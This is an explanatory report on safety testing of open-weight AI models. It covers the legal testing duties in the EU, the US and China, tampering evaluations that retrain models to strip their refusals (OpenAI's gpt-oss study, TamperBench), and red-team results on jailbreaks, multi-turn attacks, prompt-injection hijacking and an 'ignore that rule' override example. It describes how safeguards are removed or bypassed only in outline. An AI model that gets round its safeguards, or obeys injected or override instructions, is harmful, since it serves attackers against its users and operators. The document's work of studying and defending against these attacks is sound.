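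Law-abiding businesses, at least, can replace an open-weight model if tests show it is unsafe. A bank that learns its customer-service model is easy to hijack can switch models, add its own filters or remove the model's access to account records. Hosting companies can do the same for all their customers at once, and a download site can remove the files to slow further copying. An agency that buys software can base contract terms on the test results.

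Testing an open-weight model helps defenders even when nothing can stop attackers from using it. Once tests show which closed model has similar hacking ability, defenders can use that closed model to look for the weaknesses an attacker is likely to find. The results also remain useful because the downloaded weights don't change.

Late results also affect policy. In November, the House chairs used CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 to argue that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in hacking. Fasano and colleagues also cited the assessment in Anthropic's own study of the model.

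The chairs also describe an attacker who broke into some of South Korea's largest banks over several days in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CAISI had already published test results for four DeepSeek models. Those results could have led a bank to strengthen its defences, but they couldn't disable the attacker's copy of the model.

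### Does publishing the weights change the legal duty to test?

The federal framework exempts models from review if their weights are published. Most laws that impose binding duties treat publication differently.

| Rules | Must the developer test? | Does publishing the weights change this? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | No, review is voluntary | Yes, open models are excluded |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not for those models. Below that level, open-source models escape some documentation duties |
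| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks under their own published framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, for many services offered to the public | Often, because the duty attaches to the service |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they tested the model and what they found. Article 53 exempts a model from this requirement if the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

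The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks it finds, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

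DeepSeek reports that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the model that started Washington's alarm about Chinese AI may well have fallen below the automatic threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

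Not every downloadable model qualifies for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to obtain separate permission. The House chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those models could lose their exemption. Most derivative models create no new duties under the guidelines, because someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

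The Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer can withdraw a closed model by turning off a service, but withdrawing an open-weight model would mean taking down the official files and asking other sites to do the same.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. These main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure, and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. Publishing a model's weights triggers the same duties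 as opening a paid service, because the law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law exempts open-weight models. California law would therefore require Meta to publish its assessment of a sufficiently large Muse Spark model even if releasing the weights let Meta avoid the federal review.

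The revenue threshold excludes some of the most important open-weight developers. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, after doubling every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would earn $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and wouldn't meet California's revenue test until 2029. A closed developer of the same size would also be excluded, but fewer small companies have closed models near the frontier than open-weight ones. Alibaba earns many times the threshold, so whether the law covers its models depends on how much computing it used to train them. It is also unclear whether California could enforce the law against Alibaba.

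China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Under this wording, DeepSeek needs an assessment for its chatbot in China but doesn't appear to need one to upload weights for people abroad to download.

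The assessment differs greatly from CAISI's. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A model could pass without being tested for its ability to break into a computer network.

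## Why is a test designed for closed models not enough for an open-weight model?

A tester who sends requests to ChatGPT gets the same model and filters as everyone else using it that week. If it refuses 95% of the tester's dangerous requests, other users can expect roughly the same. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and retrain it. The 95% refusal rate then applies only to people who use the model as the developer released it. To find out what anyone else could do with it, testers have to change the model themselves and test it again.

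### What does a tampering evaluation add?

A tampering evaluation tests a model after it has been modified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of test as essential for judging the worst an open-weight model could do.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions. Testers then retrain it, and it answers all 100. Of those answers, 10 might be correct, or 80. The refusals have failed either way, but a criminal gains far more from 80 correct answers than from 10. The original refusal rate doesn't predict how willing the modified model is to help or how good its help is, so a tampering evaluation should measure both.

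Developers of closed models already do part of the testing an open-weight model needs. OpenAI gave outside evaluators versions of GPT-5 without safeguards, so the evaluators could see what the model would do for someone who got past every refusal. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it to have new skills, and testing it without safeguards doesn't cover those.

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, so those models can have the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune. The paper argues that restricting open-weight models would leave this weakness in place. That is a good reason to run tampering evaluations on closed models that customers can fine-tune. But OpenAI can inspect a customer's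 training examples, test the resulting model and shut it down, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

A tampering evaluation can show that a model is easy to misuse, but it can't prove that a model is hard to misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible modification would take far too much computing, and that small differences in how testers retrain a model can change the result. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small update to the model's parameters. When other researchers have attacked these defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

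If a model does well in a tampering evaluation, it means the testers failed with the methods and budget they had, and someone else may still succeed. *TamperTest*, a testing tool, measures a model's behaviour throughout the retraining instead of only before and after. This can reveal differences between two models that end up equally unsafe, such as when one becomes unsafe almost at once and the other only after much longer retraining.

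### OpenAI attacks its own model

The best-documented tampering evaluation by a developer is OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then tampered with the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

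OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become with further training, and whether releasing it would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from other models. They trained one version to refuse almost nothing and found it kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, the two areas where OpenAI thought an attacker might push the model over one of the company's danger thresholds.

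OpenAI calls that threshold "High". A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
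| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below the experts and o3 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below the experts and o3 |

*Results from Wallace and colleagues. They did not calculate the expert scores in the same way for every test. The 80% combines the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% is the score that one expert in five would beat.*

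The long written answers show most clearly why testing the released model wasn't enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts. The zero therefore didn't measure how much useful knowledge the model had.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology, but its lead was small. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding mistakes in published procedures. On the unpublished procedures, it was clearly ahead of all three of the other open-weight models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the worst-case versions averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek.

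The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and then tested it on harder, professional ones. It scored slightly higher than the original, but by too little to rule out chance, and it still scored below o3. Without hints, no model succeeded in any of the five simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could try that many times on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

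The two results differ partly because the original gpt-oss refused many of the biology questions but none of the hacking challenges. Removing its refusals therefore revealed ability in biology that the refusals had hidden, but made no difference in hacking. A tester would have had to try both to know this.

### Did the results justify the release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after retraining. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because an existing open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues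 (2026) wrote more cautiously that the results led them to believe the added harm from the release was limited.

The comparison with other open-weight models is convincing because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss and not the other three, which if anything overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. An attacker who already had Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking would have gained little from gpt-oss.

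But if every developer reasons this way, the danger can grow without any single release seeming to add much. If ten models in a row each scored 3 points more than the last, the best available score would rise by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers also need to consider a model's absolute level of risk.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgement of the absolute risk, because the company hasn't published the scores that would count as High. METR (2025), one of the outside groups that reviewed the study, asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't say what they were or why it chose them. METR noted that o3 was already close to High and had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, so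 that test seemed especially important to the decision. Readers can see that the retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far o3 was from the High threshold.

METR and the other reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The reviewers persuaded OpenAI to improve the study by adding training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures and replacing a version of one test that had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight and lists the request for clear criteria as only partly met.

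The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations its staff could carry out in 14 working days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI made it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions didn't change.

The study also leaves out some of the people who might modify the model. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. The company might have more money and better data than OpenAI's imagined attacker, and a criminal could then use those weights without doing any of the retraining. Wallace and colleagues add that their training dataset was fairly small and that more elaborate tools might have gotten better results from the model.

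Despite these gaps, OpenAI asked the right question before the release, when a bad answer could still have stopped it. But the reassuring answer was about a model from August 2025. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which a year later came close to Claude Mythos Preview in hacking before anyone had retrained it.

### Testing whether a safeguard lasts

Tampering evaluations can also show which safeguards are worth having. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the models did about equally well on biology, so cutting the data seemed to have achieved little.

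UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI got a much better result. They found that removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining as defences added later, with little loss of performance. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the difference. Halving the amount of biology in some datasets still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

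A model that was not trained on dangerous material may still be able to use it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper. A model with a web browser can search for such sources itself. A tampering evaluation that tests only the model's memory would therefore miss part of the risk.

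### Does the gap grow with the size of the model?

Most developers don't have OpenAI's resources, so it would help to know which models need this kind of test most. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studies five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The paper defines the "safety gap" as the difference in usable dangerous ability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

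The ideal test would ask realistic dangerous questions and check the answers against correct ones, but publishing the answers would itself be dangerous. The researchers therefore measured two things separately. They put 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking to each model and counted how many it answered. They also gave it nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. Then they multiplied the results:

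usable dangerous ability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions correct

The smallest Llama model got about 55% of the biology knowledge questions right, and the largest got about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards answered up to 95%.

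Suppose the small and the large model each answer 4% of the dangerous requests before modification and 80% afterwards. The small model's score rises from 0.02 to 0.44, a gap of 0.42, and the large model's rises from 0.03 to 0.68, a gap of 0.65. Yet the two models look almost equally safe before modification. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that real results for both the Llama and the Qwen models followed this general pattern. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would have missed almost all of the growth in risk.

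The formula may understate how much the gap grows with size. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest Llama model's score drops from 55% to 40%, and the largest model's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's score is then about twice the smallest's, up from about one and a half times before the correction.

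Some of the study's other weaknesses could have the opposite effect. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions may give poor practical instructions, in which case the scores exaggerate the danger. One method of removing the safeguards made a model's answers to ordinary questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the other method barely affected them. Only one method was feasible for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and only on a compressed copy.

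They also studied just two families of models, with fairly ordinary safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a wider selection but did not repeat the earlier measurements. They applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

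The researchers counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, the results would have been misleading. When they made Qwen3-8B as compliant as they could, it would agree to almost anything, but it lost much of its ability to help, and its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule in place, at least one modification pushed each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Researchers had added defences against tampering to five of the 21 models. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% even before any attack, so few people would choose to use the model.

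Hossain and colleagues then tried some of the modifications on two larger models:

| Larger model | Harmfulness after modification | Harmfulness of the 8-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, first modification | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B, another modification | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.83 |

These results suggest that a larger model is no harder to modify. They don't confirm that the safety gap grows with size, because the judge rated how convincing an answer was, not whether it was correct. The evidence for a growing gap still comes mainly from the 2025 study of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but the explanation is simple enough to apply to other models. If developers make models more knowledgeable without making their safeguards harder to remove, an attacker who removes them gets access to more knowledge.

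The largest models are expensive to retrain, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from modifying them comes mostly from attackers with plenty of money and expertise. But if just one such attacker publishes the modified weights, other people can download them without knowing how to repeat the work.

### One model family in 37

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face by October 2025, counting only organisations that had released a model that year. They read the technical documents for each organisation's most downloaded model or model family, and only the documents for gpt-oss reported a tampering evaluation.

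The nine models with no reported tampering test included ones from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. American companies publish much more than Chinese ones about the dangerous abilities of their leading closed models, but four of the five American developers in this group reported no more about tampering than the Chinese ones did. The omission is less worrying for several of the ten models because they were small. Casper and colleagues also caution that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

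A larger review found much the same. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open-weight ones. Their paper for RAND, an American research institute, proposes four approaches, together called "proportional evaluation". They reviewed how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

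That means at least 19 of the 37 families met none of the criteria, so the low total isn't just due to developers narrowly missing a demanding standard. However, the review counts every family equally, regardless of how many people use it. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier count, since Casper worked on both. It ends before the releases of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

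At least one developer now accepts that open-weight models need stricter limits before release. Z.AI reported no tampering evaluation for GLM-4.5, but it took this position in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026. A closed developer can let a model get closer to a dangerous level of ability because it can still rely on filters and monitoring. Suppose a closed developer adds protections when a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous skills. Under the framework's reasoning, an open-weight developer should act at a lower score, perhaps 50%, to leave room for abilities that others may add after release.

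A tampering evaluation would help a developer decide how large a safety margin to leave. A margin of 10 points is generous if retraining raises the model's score by 2, but too small if retraining raises it by 15.

### Are refusal tests pointless?

Measuring an open-weight model's refusals is mostly a waste of time if the concern is a determined attacker, who can remove them and so has little reason to care how well the model refused at the start. Hossain and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a harmfulness score of 0.64 before they changed anything, and its worst score afterwards was 0.90. The other models of about that size without special defences ended up between 0.86 and 0.90.

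Casper and colleagues also warn that if evaluators look only at the released version of a model, developers have a reason to add superficial safeguards that improve the score and do little else. A company shouldn't use a high refusal rate as evidence that its open-weight model is safe from misuse by skilled criminals.

But most people who use these models aren't skilled criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the ability nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Many don't choose the model they use. A teenager using a homework app built on Mistral-7B-Instruct gets whatever refusals the app's developer left in place, and a score of 0.64 matters a great deal to that teenager.

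Businesses also need to know how well a released model follows their instructions, which a tampering evaluation doesn't measure. Suppose a shop tells its chat assistant never to reveal a staff discount code, and a customer tells it to ignore that rule. OpenAI found that the gpt-oss models were generally worse than o4-mini at following the business's instructions in conflicts like this, although they resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. A shop that reads those results can keep the code out of the assistant's instructions.

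Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Two of the nine modifications that Hossain and colleagues tested used harmless training material, of the kind a company might use to adapt a model to its own work. After this training, Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after the malicious modifications. A typical company would probably get a lower score than 0.35, because the researchers tried up to 40 settings for each modification and reported the most harmful result that met their rule, although a company might not know which settings to avoid.

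Flaws are harder to fix after release in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Tse and colleagues note that when many products use the same open-weight model, they can all inherit the same flaw, and each company has to install any fix itself. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the refusal test before deploying the new version. It also needs the original model's score to tell whether fine-tuning did any damage.

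Evaluators also have to measure refusals when they test a model's ability, because retraining can turn a refusal into a correct answer much more easily than it can supply missing knowledge. METR asked OpenAI to separate the questions that gpt-oss had refused from those it could not answer.

The two kinds of test inform different decisions. A school choosing a homework assistant needs to know the refusal rate of the version its pupils will use. A developer about to publish the weights of a powerful model needs to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. If the developer can run only one thorough test before the release, it should be the tampering evaluation, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are published, while other people can still measure refusals then.

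## What have tests of open-weight models found?

The leading open-weight models are good at hacking, though they score below the strongest closed ones on most tests. They differ widely in what they refuse. When Arena, which ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models the same dangerous requests in December 2026, the most compliant model helped about twelve times as often as the least compliant. Closed models also differ widely, so the fact that a model's weights are public isn't enough to predict how it will answer.

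### How well can open-weight models hack?

CAISI used two main hacking benchmarks in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. ExploitBench has 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for reaching any of 16 milestones, the most serious of which is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University.

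| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

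*Selected results from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Higher means more capable.*

GLM-5.2 roughly matched the closed models on the science and mathematics questions, where all four models scored above 90%, but it was well behind on hacking and on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described it as between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming.

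CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion on its short tasks. Irregular, which ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, put it in a similar range but found it less reliable than closed models of similar ability.

Irregular tested GLM-5.2 on three sets of tasks. It did best on the short technical tasks, including three that required several steps and a new approach after the first one failed. It solved none of the open-ended tasks, in which it had to look for vulnerabilities in real software. It also solved none of the multistage attacks, although it often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in before getting stuck. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on those attacks. AISI also saw GLM-5.2 stall partway through a simulated network, so the weakness probably isn't specific to Irregular's tests.

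The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 later in July had similar results. According to NIST, K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 still scored 32% because it got partial credit for earlier milestones.

K3 did better in The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten.

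NIST concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself once someone had given it a way in. K3 succeeded in one run, on a simulated network with no defenders, and it trailed the best closed models. A small business with poor security should probably still worry about that success.

### GLM-5.3 and the problem of partial credit

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, scored 78.0%.

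Anthropic's researchers also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 of 410 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is much higher, at 54.4%. The two figures for GLM-5.3 are consistent if Z.ai gave credit for partial progress, as CAISI did. Comparing Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's for Mythos Preview would make GLM-5.3 look far stronger, although it scored slightly lower in Anthropic's tests.

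The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks based on open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that, though the ExploitBench result is stronger.

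In a less artificial test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This shows that the model's skill extends beyond benchmark tasks with known answers, but a single session led by an expert can't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

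On some tests, an open-weight model has done about as well as the leading closed models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* gives each model 100 practice websites and services, without their source code, and counts one as solved only if the model proves every stage of the attack. In the 25 November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 solved 22, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the closed Grok 4.6 each solved 21. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12.

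A difference of one website is not meaningful here. But an evaluator who uses the public version of a closed model may be measuring its filters as well as its ability. For its capability tests, CAISI had versions of the closed models without filters. Without that access, testers can underestimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in ability.

### Did GLM-5.2 refuse anything?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks and found that it refused none of them. The biology tasks were "dual-use", meaning the knowledge involved has both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web.

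CAISI seemed to find the opposite when it asked GLM-5.2 for help with 30 hacking tasks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of the requests, and still refused most when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some of the answers it gave may have been of little use.

But CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for an exploit without mentioning any plan to misuse it, and the model never refused. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a bad purpose. If SaferAI's hacking tasks didn't include one either, the two groups' findings agree.

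A model that refuses none of these tasks hasn't entirely failed, because security teams build exploits to check their own systems. But attackers have no reason to announce an illegal purpose, so a model that refuses only when they do will stop very few of them.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. The testers measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but they did not check whether the answer was correct. The results therefore do not show whether GLM-5.2's answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

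GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones.

An open-weight model's resistance to hijacking is more useful than its refusals. A criminal will want to remove the refusals, but a company that uses the model to read its email will want to keep the resistance, because the company would be the victim of a hijacking.

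### One question or a whole conversation?

How often open-weight models refuse harmful requests depends a lot on how they are tested. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025), researchers at Cisco sent 1,024 single requests to each of eight open-weight models. They then had another AI model pursue 96 harmful goals in conversations averaging five to ten turns, adapting its messages to the answers it got.

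| Model | Success with one request | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Z.AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

*Attack success rates from Cisco's tests. Lower is safer.*

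The average attack success rate rose from 13% for single requests to 64% for conversations. Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. The models' ranking by resistance to attack also changed. Gemma rose from fifth to first, while Phi-4 fell from joint first to fourth.

The single requests and the conversations used different sets of goals, so the choice of goals could explain some of the increase. But the increase is much too large and consistent to dismiss. A company that tests its chat assistant only with single questions will miss most of what a patient attacker could get from it.

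Gemma's first place is harder to interpret because the model, with only a billion parameters, was by far the smallest tested and may sometimes have failed to follow the attacker's requests rather than refused them. Cisco used its own commercial testing product and recommends products of that kind in the report. It tested no closed models, so the results can't show whether open-weight models do worse than closed ones.

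### Fifteen models and 735 requests

Arena's December 2026 test covered models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its staff searched 180,000 real conversations between people and AI models and chose 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy. Arena gave each of the 15 open-weight models every request five times, in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and used AI judges to decide whether the model had helped.

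On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, helped least, at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash helped most, at 44.2%.

Repeating a request made help more likely. The models helped at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests on average, and M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If M3.1 Flash had had the same independent 44.2% chance of helping in every run, it would have helped at least once with about 95% of the requests:

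1 − (1 − 0.442)^5 ≈ 0.95

Whether the model helped depended partly on the request. It refused or failed to help with nearly a third of the requests all five times, and helped with others unusually often. A developer could use the five runs to find which kinds of request the model's refusal training missed.

The models helped with fraud more often (18.9% of runs) than with hacking (11.6%). When a model began by using a tool, it went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing a reply.

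In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before refusing. Its first action may have been harmless, such as looking through files. But a tester who reads only the final reply could record a refusal even though the model had already done part of the work.

Arena called this ranking a preview. It hadn't yet tested GPT, Claude or Gemini this way, though it planned to test closed models next.

### The terrorism pilot

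Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models in its July 2026 pilot, of which only 4 were closed. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests about terrorist activity, asking each question once with no follow-up. It then compared the answers with the results of equivalent web searches and found that about a third gave meaningful help beyond what a search would find.

The models refused 57% of the requests completely. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 reacts to what users say about their purpose.

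The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests about topics such as avoiding detection and planning operations. Developers seem to have trained the models mainly on the topics they expected people to ask about. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified, so it may have missed similar gaps.

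Two of the 27 models were versions of open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model answered the same number of requests, these two raised the overall share of requests not fully refused from about 39% to 43%. Including them makes sense in a study of what terrorists could download, but the average then covers modified models as well as those the developers released.

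Closed and open-weight models were mixed in the ranking. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with a model from MiniMax close behind. The pilot included only four closed models and about 90 answers per model, so it gives weak evidence about closed models as a group. But it shows that an open-weight model that still has its original safeguards can do as well as a good closed one.

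### What happens when testers use one method for both?

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, tests open-weight and closed models with the same benchmarks and keeps the questions private. As of early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 reports on individual models. The five newest all covered closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

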